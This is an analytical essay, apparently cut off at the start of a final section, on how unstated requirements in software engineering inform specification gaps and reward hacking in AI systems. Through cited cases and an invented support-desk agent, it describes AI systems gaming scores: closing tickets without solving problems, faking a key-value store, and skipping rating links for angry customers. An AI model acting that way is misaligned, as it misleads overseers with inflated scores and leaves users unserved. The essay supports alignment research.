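# Tacit requirements in software engineering as evidence about specification gaps in AI objectives

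## Unstated requirements in software and gaps in AI objectives

Requirements engineering is the work of finding out what a software system must do, writing it down, and checking that the finished system does it. Software projects regularly miss requirements that nobody wrote down, and researchers have studied how this happens through surveys, workplace observation, experiments and defect records. Developers of AI systems have a related problem. The prompt, tests or numerical score they give a system to maximise also leave things out, and the system sometimes scores well by doing what nobody wanted. Whether the software findings can predict that behaviour depends on what the two problems have in common, and a small invented case helps to distinguish the two.

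A company records its customers' complaints as tickets. The manager, who has a backlog, installs a support agent and instructs it only to keep the number of open tickets as low as possible. The agent could be an ordinary program that follows a programmer's rules, or an AI system that reads the messages and chooses its own replies. Either way, the number of open tickets soon falls almost to zero, because the agent thanks each customer and closes the ticket. Most of the customers still have the problem they wrote in about, which nobody had told the agent to solve.

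### What the instruction left out

A requirement is something a system must do or respect to satisfy the people who need it, whether or not anyone has written it down. A specification is the document, prompt, test suite, or reward function that the builder or the AI system receives. A reward function assigns a number to an AI system's behaviour during training. A specification gap is a requirement that the specification does not express. The manager's instruction had a specification gap because it left out "solve the customer's problem", which was a requirement from the start.

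Authors define these terms differently. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses "requirements" only for what someone has recorded and "stakeholder intent" for what people actually want. It calls the difference the "requirement gap". The gap can arise because something was left out, because the wording is ambiguous (the networking team and the billing team read "prioritize VIP traffic" differently), because two stated demands conflict, or because people's wishes change after the requirements are written. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stated from true requirements and calls the difference a specification gap, which is close to the usage here.

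Liu and colleagues also examined 100 recorded sessions in which people worked with coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code over many steps with little supervision. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added in later messages, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself. The 56% probably excludes gaps that nobody noticed, because a requirement could be counted only after it had surfaced.

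The usual remedy is elicitation, which means finding out requirements from people, documents and observation. Interviews are the most common technique, according to *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016). How well elicitation can work depends on why the requirement went unstated, and there are three different reasons in the support desk example.

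The requirement that the agent solve the problem is *implicit*. The manager didn't state it because it seems to follow from a support desk's purpose, but she would have said so at once if anyone had asked.

Her most experienced employee can tell from a customer's "fine, thanks" whether the matter is settled or the customer has given up. The agent needs to do this too, but the employee cannot say how she does it and may not notice that she does. This requirement is *tacit*, meaning that someone holds it without stating it, often because they cannot put it into words.

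Then the agent goes live and works through the night. Customers abroad wake up to find that it closed their tickets before they read the reply, and they want to be able to reopen them without explaining the problem again. Nobody had this requirement when people closed tickets by hand during office hours. It is an *emergent* requirement, one that appears only when the company builds or uses the system.

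A direct question would uncover the implicit requirement but probably not the tacit one. No question asked at the start of the project could have uncovered the emergent one.

The literature does not separate these terms in this way. In *The Meaning of Tacit Knowledge*, Dampney, Busch and Richards call definitions of tacit knowledge "extremely varied". Some authors hold that nobody can ever put it into words, while others hold that doing so only takes time and effort. Ferrari and colleagues count as tacit anything that a customer knows and does not pass on, for whatever reason, which includes both the manager's omission and the employee's ear for tone. Emebo, Varde and Daramola (2021), in *Common Sense Knowledge, Ontology and Text Mining for Implicit Requirements*, define implicit requirements as assumed needs that nobody elicited, but explain them with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark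 that we know more than we can tell, which is the standard description of *tacit* knowledge. Software textbooks also use "emergent" for properties of a whole system that no single component has. A figure for "tacit requirements" may therefore include many things that the client would have said if asked.

### Who knows what

Requirements researchers often sort knowledge by who has it. The labels come from a 2002 press briefing by Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, who spoke of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023), in *Knowns and Unknowns*, credit Gervasi and colleagues with adding the missing combination, the unknown known. Ferrari and colleagues illustrate the classes from practice interviews in which customers brought ideas for new software to an analyst, the person whose job is to work out the requirements:

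- **Known knowns** are relevant facts that pass successfully from customer to analyst.
- **Known unknowns** are things the customer has not said but the analyst knows or suspects that the customer could say. One customer wanted a web platform for monitoring projects funded by the European Union. The analyst knew that some procedure for monitoring them must already exist, and could ask about it.
- **Unknown knowns** are things the customer knows and does not pass on, while the analyst has no idea that they exist. An art historian wanted software to help attribute paintings to artists. He never mentioned that many of the pictures he cared about existed only on paper. It came out when the analyst asked whether the files were .jpg or .tiff.
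- **Unknown unknowns** are relevant facts that neither of them has. A customer and the analyst discussed the functions and safety of a smart elevator at length, and neither thought of certification.

Researchers define these categories slightly differently. Sporsem and colleagues class known unknowns as things users do not know or have forgotten, whereas for Ferrari and colleagues the customer has the information. All agree that unknown knowns are the difficult category, because someone has the knowledge but nobody asks for it. In *Requirements Elicitation*, a survey of techniques, Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013) saw only limited potential for workshops and prototypes to uncover this knowledge. They attributed discovery through observation or scenarios to serendipity, and for interviews they could recommend only open-ended questions.

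Clients sometimes withhold knowledge a project needs on purpose, for personal advantage. For example, a team leader whose bonus depends on the ticket count may keep quiet about how many closed tickets come back. Sometimes clients withhold knowledge by accident because they do not see its value, as with the art historian's paper archive. A client may also try to share it and fail. One of Ferrari's customers wanted to preserve the shades of a wall but could only describe this as "taking light into account". Some clients do not realise they have the knowledge at all. Sporsem and colleagues followed ship surveyors at work and found them relying on "gut feeling" that had never reached the developers of their software. The researchers think that withholding is usually unintentional.

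Ferrari and colleagues write one version of this down formally, using predicates from Gervasi's framework. Let *k\** be a piece of information, *c* the customer and *a* the analyst. Then *k\** is tacit when

$$\text{relevant}(k^*) \land \text{accessible}_c(k^*) \land \neg\text{expressible}_c(k^*) \land \text{articulated}_c(k) \land \neg\text{accessible}_a(k^*)$$

The formula describes information that matters to the project and that the customer has in mind but cannot express properly. The customer instead says something related, *k*, from which the analyst cannot get to *k\**. This is narrower than the "for any reason" definition that the same paper starts from. "Solve the customer's problem" fails the third condition, that the customer cannot express the information, because the manager could have expressed it in four words. She said instead that there were too many open tickets, which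 was connected with what she meant, and a human listener would have made the connection.

That is why leaving things unsaid is normally harmless, and even useful. People who share an understanding of a subject can leave out a lot of tedious detail, in requirements documents as well as in conversation. Problems arise when one side wrongly believes that the understanding is shared. People involved in requirements work come from different professions and cultures, so it is hard to tell beforehand which assumptions they have in common.

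Instructions to AI systems also leave requirements unstated. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) collects everyday examples. A user who asks a system to "delete old documents to free up space" does not want to lose active projects or files that have no backup. A user who wants an email thread forwarded to a new vendor expects internal comments about pricing to be removed first. Whether an AI system shares enough background to act on such expectations is an empirical question. Krentsel and colleagues argue that coding agents often lack the knowledge of a particular field or organisation that experienced developers use to fill in omissions.

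The four classes also assume a client and an analyst, whereas the person who types a prompt or writes a reward function usually plays both parts, so no second person is there to suspect that something is missing. However, an AI agent can often look for missing information itself. In the example that Liu and colleagues use throughout, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, with only the reply lost, so the retry charges customers twice. At the start neither the user nor the agent knows this, which makes it an unknown unknown, but the four classes have no separate place for knowledge that the agent could find in the logs.

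### Scores, and how systems game them

The number of open tickets is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what people want. AI training almost always needs a proxy. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of NetHack, a computer game whose final goal is so hard to reach that a system rewarded only for reaching it would learn nothing. Developers therefore commonly reward the game score, which rises with each monster killed. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

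*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gave the usual definition of specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation function and the developers or users did not intend it. Reward hacking is specification gaming of a training reward or an automatic score. Some authors restrict "reward hacking" to training, while many others, including Dharna and colleagues, use it interchangeably with "specification gaming". Both Krakovna's and Dharna's groups have published collections of cases.

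Dharna and colleagues separate two ways in which a task can invite gaming. In the first, the score is flawed, and the system does well through behaviour that the scoring rules allow. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. In the second, the score may be reasonable, but the designers left a constraint implicit in the environment. A simulated robot that should have learned to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a bug in the simulated physics. Krakovna and colleagues note that such assumptions, like the assumption that the physics has no exploitable bugs, are mostly details that never occurred to the designer.

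The support agent can do either. If it closes tickets without solving anything, the score is at fault, and the manager should count something else, such as problems that customers confirm as solved. If it finds that its account has permission to take the complaint form offline, changing the score would not help much, and she should withdraw the permission. If it merges a thousand unrelated tickets into one, the cause could be a bad way of counting or a missing limit on the merge function. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the two "necessarily fuzzy", because rewards and constraints together specify a task.

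Krentsel and colleagues report a real case in which both the specification and the test data were at fault. A coding agent had the task of speeding up a key-value store, a database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made the store six times faster, and the result passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program could regenerate them on demand. The specification did not say that a store must store what clients give it, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they had not thought to say so. The test data was also unlike anything real clients would send. Fixing one of these faults would not have fixed the other.

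Whether a count of specification gaming includes violations of stated requirements depends on the definition used. In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, an AI customer-service agent is instructed to send every customer a rating link at the end of the conversation. The agent games the specification if it omits the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. The prompt stated this requirement, but the score didn't enforce it. Krentsel and colleagues would call this an "evaluation gap", a failure to check something already stated, and they exclude such cases from reward hacking. Research on *unstated* requirements explains little about an agent that disregards a stated one, so gaming rates that include such cases will be higher than specification gaps alone can explain.

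### From a gap to an unnoticed failure

The manager ends up with customers whose problems are unsolved and a report that looks excellent only if the specification lacks a requirement, the system does something that requirement would have ruled out, and nobody notices. The share of tasks that end this way is the share with a gap, times the share of those in which the system acts in the gap, times the share of those that go unnoticed. Even if the first share is high, the product is small when either of the others is small.

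Software studies are most directly relevant to the first step. The same sort of people specify software and AI objectives, and they have the same trouble saying what they know. The manager's omission is the same whether a programmer or an AI system reads her instruction. Emergent requirements also occur in both cases, since they come from using the system.

The analogy is weakest at the second step. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) contrasts experienced developers, who may question a contradictory requirement or ask for clarification, with AI systems that may instead build something plausible from a flawed specification. The paper argues for this contrast but does not measure it, and it overstates the difference, since Liu and colleagues gave the agents in their tests a tool for questioning the user. A more basic difference is the pressure on an AI system to raise its score. Krentsel and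 colleagues compare two programs with the same fault, a race condition, in which the result depends on how parallel operations happen to be timed. The fault is an ordinary bug if it was introduced by oversight and the tests missed it, but it is reward hacking if an agent removed the locks that prevented it because the program then ran faster, and the tests let it through because they lacked the workload that would expose it. Studies of human programmers can show how often people fill a gap wrongly, but they can show much less about a system that tries many candidate solutions and keeps whichever scores best.

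Software research has records of requirements that people discovered during testing, operation and audits. These records can show where people find omissions and how late. They are a less certain guide to gaming, because people often discover a missing requirement in ordinary software when something breaks or a user complains, whereas gaming by definition improves the figure that people are watching. The support agent looks best on the manager's chart on the day it closes every ticket, so she will have to learn of the problem some other way, most likely from a customer who writes in again.

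## Why specifications are incomplete and what optimisation does with the omissions

While employees closed tickets by hand, a fall in the number of open tickets was good news, because they normally closed a ticket only after solving the problem. The manager relied on this when she instructed the agent but did not mention it. Requirements engineers have a formal way of writing down the assumptions behind an instruction, which explains how this one could fail even though the agent followed it exactly.

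### The assumptions behind a specification

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed the account in the 1990s. Zave writes on her website that, for requirements, the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". The environment is the part of the world that the software is supposed to affect.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the example of a customer who wants a lift to come when somebody presses the button. The software can only switch the motor on and off, set its direction and read a sensor at each floor, so the developers also need some facts about the building. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. Software that stops the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the owner later fits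 a car that travels 14 inches after the motor stops, passengers will trip over the step, even though the software still meets its specification.

The general relation is

$$S, W \models R$$

where *R* stands for the requirements, *S* for the specification and *W* for the assumptions about the world. The symbol ⊨ (entails) means that *R* is true whenever *S* and *W* both are. Jackson, who writes *E* instead of *W*, insists that *R* must follow from the two with no further knowledge of the environment.

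In the support desk example, *R* is that customers' problems are solved and *S* is that the agent keeps the number of open tickets as low as possible. The missing *W* is that a ticket closes only when the problem is solved. Without *W*, *S* does not entail *R*, because the agent can satisfy *S* by thanking all the customers and closing their tickets while their problems remain unsolved.

An assumption can also be present but false. In *From Worlds to Machines*, Axel van Lamsweerde describes a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the motor speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to start. But the motor also speeds up when the air conditioner comes on, so a controller that meets its specification could release the brake when the driver only wants to cool down. Jackson gives a more serious example from the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where in 1979 a control panel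 showed a valve as shut when it was open, which contributed to the accident. The indicator depended only on the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve, a proxy for the valve's position that was reliable only as long as the valve followed the magnet.

*The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) explains that, on Zave and Jackson's account, requirements work is complete once engineers have found a specification *S* and a set of assumptions about the world *W* that together satisfy the requirements *R*. It is hard to know when they have done so because, as Jackson points out, any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. In a typical example from *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which applies the scheme to machine learning, a vehicle that reliably detects crossings and brakes for them keeps pedestrians safe provided that the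 crossing is visible.

Jackson adds that *W* has to describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, and that changes in human habits are notoriously hard to predict. The manager's assumption was true before the agent started work, and the agent's actions made it false.

### What people leave to default

Reiter's default logic offers a model of why the manager never mentioned her assumption. It formalises rules that people apply unless they know of a reason not to. The usual example is

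$$\frac{\text{Bird}(x) : M\,\text{Flies}(x)}{\text{Flies}(x)}$$

If *x* is a bird, and assuming that *x* flies is consistent with everything known (this is what *M* means), the rule is to believe that *x* flies. In ordinary logic a conclusion stays valid however many facts one adds, but a default conclusion may have to be withdrawn, as this one must be when one learns that *x* is a penguin.

Burnay, Jureta and Faulkner (2012), in *Context-Driven Elicitation of Default Requirements*, apply this to what clients say in interviews. In their invented example, an employee who chooses transport companies for a logistics firm tells an analyst that the companies must be punctual. She doesn't know whether one of them, Planes&Co, is punctual, but she assumes it is because it owns its vehicles and she has heard nothing to the contrary. An analyst who records only "must be punctual" will specify a system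 that ignores vehicle ownership and so decides differently from the employee. Asking about ownership may uncover another default, for example that a company owns whatever vehicles appear on its balance sheet, and the analyst has to keep asking until she reaches something the employee knows rather than assumes. Clients may leave such rules unsaid for the same reasons they leave other knowledge unsaid.

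The manager's rule was

$$\frac{\text{Closed}(t) : M\,\text{Solved}(t)}{\text{Solved}(t)}$$

The manager's rule that a closed ticket means a solved problem worked well with human employees. When the agent closes every ticket, nothing on her chart contradicts the rule, so she still believes that the problems are solved.

Burnay and colleagues also tested how much defaults depend on circumstances, using about 260 students. The students read that transport with its own infrastructure, such as railways and waterways, is usually reliable, but that trains had become unreliable. They then said whether a company could still trust boats. The default answer is yes, because unreliable trains do not contradict the rule for boats. Changing one detail of the story changed many answers. In one group, 79% applied the default at first, but only 9% did so after reading that the two kinds of transport worked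 in very similar ways. In another group, the share fell from 43% to 7% when the story moved from the present to 2025.

The results support the idea that a default depends on the setting in which someone formed it. They are weaker evidence for any more exact claim, because the share of students who applied the default to the unaltered story already ranged from 33% to 79% between groups. The students were also judging a rule from a newspaper rather than one of their own, so the experiment cannot show how many defaults real clients leave out.

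### Why nobody writes the complete contract

The manager could try to write all of her defaults into the instruction. Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem with contracts, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the conclusions of that work also apply to reward functions. A *complete contingent contract* would state what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall far short of this. Even a seemingly complete agreement, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, leaves exceptions unstated. Neither side expects delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

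People leave gaps in contracts because they cannot think of everything, and because thinking and drafting take time. They leave out some matters because no court could verify them, and others on purpose because they expect to know more later and renegotiate. Designers of AI systems leave gaps for closely similar reasons. They overlook side effects, stop engineering at some point, cannot turn some goals into a reward with known techniques, and plan to revise the reward later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which have far too many possible outputs for anyone to assign each one the right reward.

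Matters that nobody can verify cause further trouble when an agent divides its effort between several tasks. In one example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from economics, teachers paid by test scores may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. In another, a repair shop that paid mechanics for each completed repair led them to mislead customers about which repairs were needed. If the manager cannot measure solved problems, she may do better to reward closed tickets only weakly, or not at all. This holds only if the agent can choose where its effort goes. If it could do nothing except solve problems, rewarding closures would do no harm.

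Human contracts work despite their gaps because laws and customs supply terms that the parties never wrote. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, since the reward function does not include vases. A person whose contract also omits vases walks around it, because she can predict that others would blame her for breaking it and she wants to avoid paying for it, losing her job or feeling ashamed. Telling the robot to disturb as little as possible is not a full substitute for these norms, because the vase hardly matters if the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need.

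Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need AI systems that can read a community's norms in this way. The robot in their example has no information about vases, whereas the coding agents that Liu and colleagues studied could often have inferred what users had left out. But a person avoids the vase both because she knows the norm and because violating it would have bad consequences for her. An AI system that can infer a missing term may still fail to act on it if only the stated score affects its training.

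### Programs that make their assumptions false

Writing an assumption down can itself create a problem. The clearest evidence comes from *reactive synthesis*, in which a tool generates a program from a logical specification. Engineers usually write the specification as "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, then the system satisfies these guarantees", and the tool looks for a program that makes this statement true however the environment behaves. In logic, such a statement is false only if the assumptions hold and the guarantees fail, so it is true whenever the assumptions fail.

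In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a football coach who promises to win a match if none of his players gets injured. He can keep his promise by winning, or by injuring one of his own players a few minutes before the end.

Their technical example is a system that must grant every request at the next step. The system may assume that requests never stop for good and that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. A generated program that never grants anything can satisfy this specification. After one request, the environment can either ask again, which violates the second assumption, or stay silent forever, which violates the first. Because an assumption fails either way, the program meets its specification even though it is useless.

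Several repairs change how much each outcome is worth. The table gives the values Bloem and colleagues use, though only their order matters.

| Outcome | Standard synthesis | Reward for meeting guarantees regardless | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold, guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Assumptions hold, guarantees fail | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Assumptions fail, guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
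| Both fail | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rewarding a system for meeting its guarantees even after an assumption fails gives it a reason to keep working. For example, an air traffic system designed for at most 100 planes should not stop serving all of them when one more arrives. However, a system that cannot meet its guarantees still scores better by breaking the assumptions. The cooperative values remove that incentive, but methods that use them must assume more about how the other components behave.

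A different repair forbids the system to break a guarantee while the environment is still meeting its assumptions. This excludes the program that never grants anything, since it breaks "grant at the next step" before the environment has broken any assumption. If the guarantee says only that a grant must come *eventually*, the program can delay forever without breaking it at any particular moment, and the trick works again. Engineers can also insist on assumptions that the environment can meet whatever the system does, though Bloem and colleagues consider this a rather strong condition. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) offers a more modest aid, an analysis that finds the positions from which a system could falsify its assumptions, for engineers to inspect. Bloem and colleagues conclude that every approach they reviewed falls short in at least one respect.

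The manager might now write: "If customers with unsolved problems report them on the complaint form, make sure that every problem is solved." An agent that takes the form offline has complied, because customers can no longer report problems on it. The result holds only if the specification counts a failed assumption as success and the system can make the assumption fail. It also concerns only what a tool is *permitted* to generate. Standard synthesis does not favour the useless program over a good one, although a tool that also tries to keep its circuits small may select the useless program if it is smaller. Training an AI system, by contrast, favours whatever scores higher.

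### A score that leaves out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when maximising an incomplete objective must end badly. In their model, people value *L* attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all increase forever. The robot maximises a proxy objective that counts only some of them.

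If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy further, so the robot would not yet have settled.

The support desk makes a small version of this. It has 100 hours of work a week to divide between replying quickly and closing tickets (*c* hours) and solving problems (*p* hours). Customers value both, and the value to them is

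$$V = \sqrt{c} + \sqrt{p}$$

Because of the square roots, each further hour on a task adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only *c*. The desk initially spends only 10 hours on closing because of the backlog.

| Closing (*c*, the proxy) | Solving (*p*) | Value (*V*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first the proxy and the value rise together, so anyone checking in the early weeks would find that the instruction works. After 50 hours the value falls while the proxy keeps rising, and after 90 hours the customers are worse off than before the agent started.

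This outcome depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall. If a rule reserved 64 hours for solving problems, the agent would stop at 36 hours of closing with a value of 14.0, which is better than at the start. In this example, the value can fall below its starting level only if solving can drop below 10 hours.

It also depends on the diminishing returns. If the value were 2*c* + *p*, it would rise from 110 at the start to 200 with every hour on closing, and the incomplete proxy would do no damage. The theorem's exact condition is that, for every level *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Given this condition, and an omitted attribute that can fall low enough, pushing *any* incomplete proxy to its limit brings the value down to *u* or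 below, whatever *u* is. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy avoids this outcome, but others may not. If the value were *c* + 2*p*, the manager's proxy would lower it from 190 to 100.

Losses can grow without limit only if the omitted attribute can also fall without limit. Suppose the agent could also borrow hours from the engineers who keep the product working, and each borrowed hour created new problems that lowered the value by one point. If it borrowed 44 hours, it would spend 144 hours on closing, and the value would be 12 − 44 = −32.

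Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then relax the model. If the robot must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, a suitable proxy cannot rise without a real gain. The agent could spend idle hours closing tickets but could not take time away from solving problems. This is difficult to enforce because nobody has listed the attributes that need protection.

The alternative is to change the proxy as circumstances change. At the start, an extra hour of closing tickets adds about 0.16 to the value and the lost hour of solving subtracts about 0.05, so counting closed tickets was the right choice on the first day. The manager's mistake was to keep that proxy after the gain and loss became equal, at 50 hours of each activity. Regular updates guarantee an improvement only if the robot doesn't waste resources, because a robot that destroys a great deal for a tiny gain in the proxy is best switched off at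 once. The robot must also change the world slowly relative to how often people check, and must not interfere with their ability to change its objective. The manager also has to know how much the omitted attribute currently matters, which she may not know if the requirement is tacit.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show when harm is certain. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is impossible. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions, possibly at random. If $J_1$ is a policy's expected score on the true reward and $J_2$ its expected score on the proxy, the pair is *hackable* when there are two policies π and π′ such that

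$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π′ to another policy π raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the proxy also counts the bedroom, it is no longer hackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Omitting the kitchen is then harmless because it matters no more than either of the rooms that count. The support desk fails this test because solving the problem matters more to customers than a quick reply.

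Even the safer cleaning proxy fails once the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic, on 60% of days, scores 0.6 on the proxy and is worth 0.6 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the bedroom on half the days scores only 0.5 but is worth 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. If the robot can choose from all random policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless, or if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. (They set aside the case where the true reward is itself constant.)

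This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation. Policies with equal proxy scores therefore lie on straight lines or flat surfaces, and so do policies of equal true value. Unless the two sets coincide, they cross, and some changes in policy raise one score while lowering the other. Considering only policies that score close to the best, or only policies that are almost free of randomness, does not prevent this. If the policies come from a finite list that includes at least two that behave differently, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, but the designer still has to find it.

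Both results hold for finite environments and for rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only discrepancy is a low score for some complicated good deed that a training process would never come across, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. They also write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

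*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what people worry about. It starts from a proxy that is correlated with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, and speaks of reward hacking when optimising the proxy makes the true reward worse than it was under that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition as

$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

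where $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ is the best policy according to the proxy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base policy.

The definitions give different results for the support desk with 64 hours reserved for solving problems. Spending 20 hours on closing and 64 on solving, and wasting the rest, scores higher on the proxy than spending 15 on closing and 85 on solving, but it is worth less to customers (12.5 against 13.1), so the proxy is hackable in the strict sense. Full optimisation, however, raises the desk's value to customers from 12.6 to 14.0, which is not reward hacking by the later definition. Whether the agent ends up at the wasteful policy or the good one depends on which policies its training finds, and Skalse and colleagues leave that question to experiments.

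## What practitioners report and what workplace observers find

Mathematical models of optimisation start with an incomplete specification. To find out how often real specifications are incomplete, some researchers have asked people who build software what goes wrong in their projects, and others have watched the people who will use the software.

### The most common complaint

In 2012 two researchers in Germany, Daniel Méndez Fernández and Stefan Wagner, started a series of international surveys called Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering (NaPiRE). *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) covers the second round, from 2014 and 2015, in which representatives of 228 companies in ten countries completed the questionnaire. They ranked the five most critical problems in their own experience from a list of 21 known from earlier studies.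 They also said which of those five had been a major cause of project failure.

Respondents most often chose "incomplete and/or hidden requirements", which 109 of them (48%) put among their five problems. If everyone had chosen at random, each problem would have received about 54 votes.

| Problem | Respondents who chose it | Those who linked it to project failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 | 43 (39%) |
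| Communication flaws between team and customer | 93 | 45 (48%) |
| Moving targets (changing goals or requirements) | 76 | 39 (51%) |
| Requirements that are too abstract | 76 | 28 (37%) |
| Not enough time | 72 | 24 (33%) |

Missing requirements were the most common complaint, but slightly more respondents linked project failure to communication flaws with the customer than to missing requirements.

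The options overlap, which makes their exact order hard to interpret. A programmer at the support desk could have filed the manager's omission under incomplete requirements, communication flaws, overly abstract requirements, or "weak access to customer needs". The incomplete requirements option covers both tacit and implicit requirements, and respondents probably put some emergent ones under moving targets.

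In the survey, agile and plan-driven firms reported incomplete or hidden requirements at almost the same rate. Across all company sizes, 44 of 91 agile firms (48%) chose this problem, as did 23 of 45 plan-driven firms (51%). One might expect agile teams to miss less, because they deliver working software in short cycles and collect the customer's reactions as they go, while plan-driven teams settle most requirements before they build. Moving targets, by contrast, were among the top five problems for plan-driven firms of every size, but among agile firms only for the large ones. Short cycles may help more with requirements that change than with requirements that nobody mentions. They may also expose omissions sooner, which a count of complaints would not show. The comparison leaves out 58 firms that mixed the two approaches, and Méndez Fernández and colleagues warn that a firm may call its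 process "Scrum", a popular agile method, without working that way.

### What teams blame

Kalinowski, Felderer and colleagues looked more closely at the answers from 14 organisations in Austria and 74 in Brazil in *Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements* (2016). Nine of the Austrian organisations and 31 of the Brazilian ones had chosen incomplete or hidden requirements as a problem, and most of these gave what they believed were the causes. The Austrians named seven causes, once each, and the Brazilians named 18, in 35 mentions. The main ones were requirements staff with too little training or experience, poor knowledge of the customer's field, unclear business needs, and poorly defined requirements, though the last is little more than another name for the problem.

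These explanations come only from people who worked for software organisations, and nearly half of the Brazilian respondents were project managers. In the full survey, 20 companies gave "customer does not know what he wants" as a cause of their problems, but customers might have described the same projects differently.

Respondents also described dealing with missing requirements by holding more reviews and meetings, writing checklists and templates, building prototypes and training their staff. Nobody mentioned watching users at work, which Kalinowski and colleagues recommend when a team knows too little about the customer's field. They call this ethnography, a social science method in which researchers learn about an activity by spending time among the people who do it.

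### What the percentages count

The 48% is a share of companies, so it does not measure how many specifications have a gap. A firm that lost one project to one missing requirement counts the same as a firm that misses requirements in every project. Méndez Fernández and colleagues stress that surveys reveal only what people perceive. People who have to explain a failed project may blame the requirements too readily, and nobody can report a gap that they did not notice. Researchers need defect records to count missing requirements. To measure how much an interview misses, they need an experiment in which they already know what the client knows.

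The Standish Group's *Chaos Report* is a better-known source on why software projects fail, and most of the causes it lists, such as a lack of user involvement, relate to requirements. Méndez Fernández and colleagues say that it has serious design flaws, and object that it examines only failed projects. Readers therefore can't tell from it whether users were more involved in successful projects.

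The NaPiRE ranking at least looks stable. Méndez Fernández and Wagner (2013), in an earlier paper also called *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, had already found incomplete requirements to be an important problem among the first 30 German companies to respond. A third round in 2018 covered 42 countries, according to *Technical Debt and Waste in Non-Functional Requirements Documentation* (2019), the first paper to use that round's data on non-functional requirements, such as speed and security. *Req-Space* (2026) still cites the 2014/15 results, together with a 2018 Project Management Institute survey in which 35% of respondents named inaccurate requirements gathering as a main cause of failure in their organisations.

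### Teams that build AI systems

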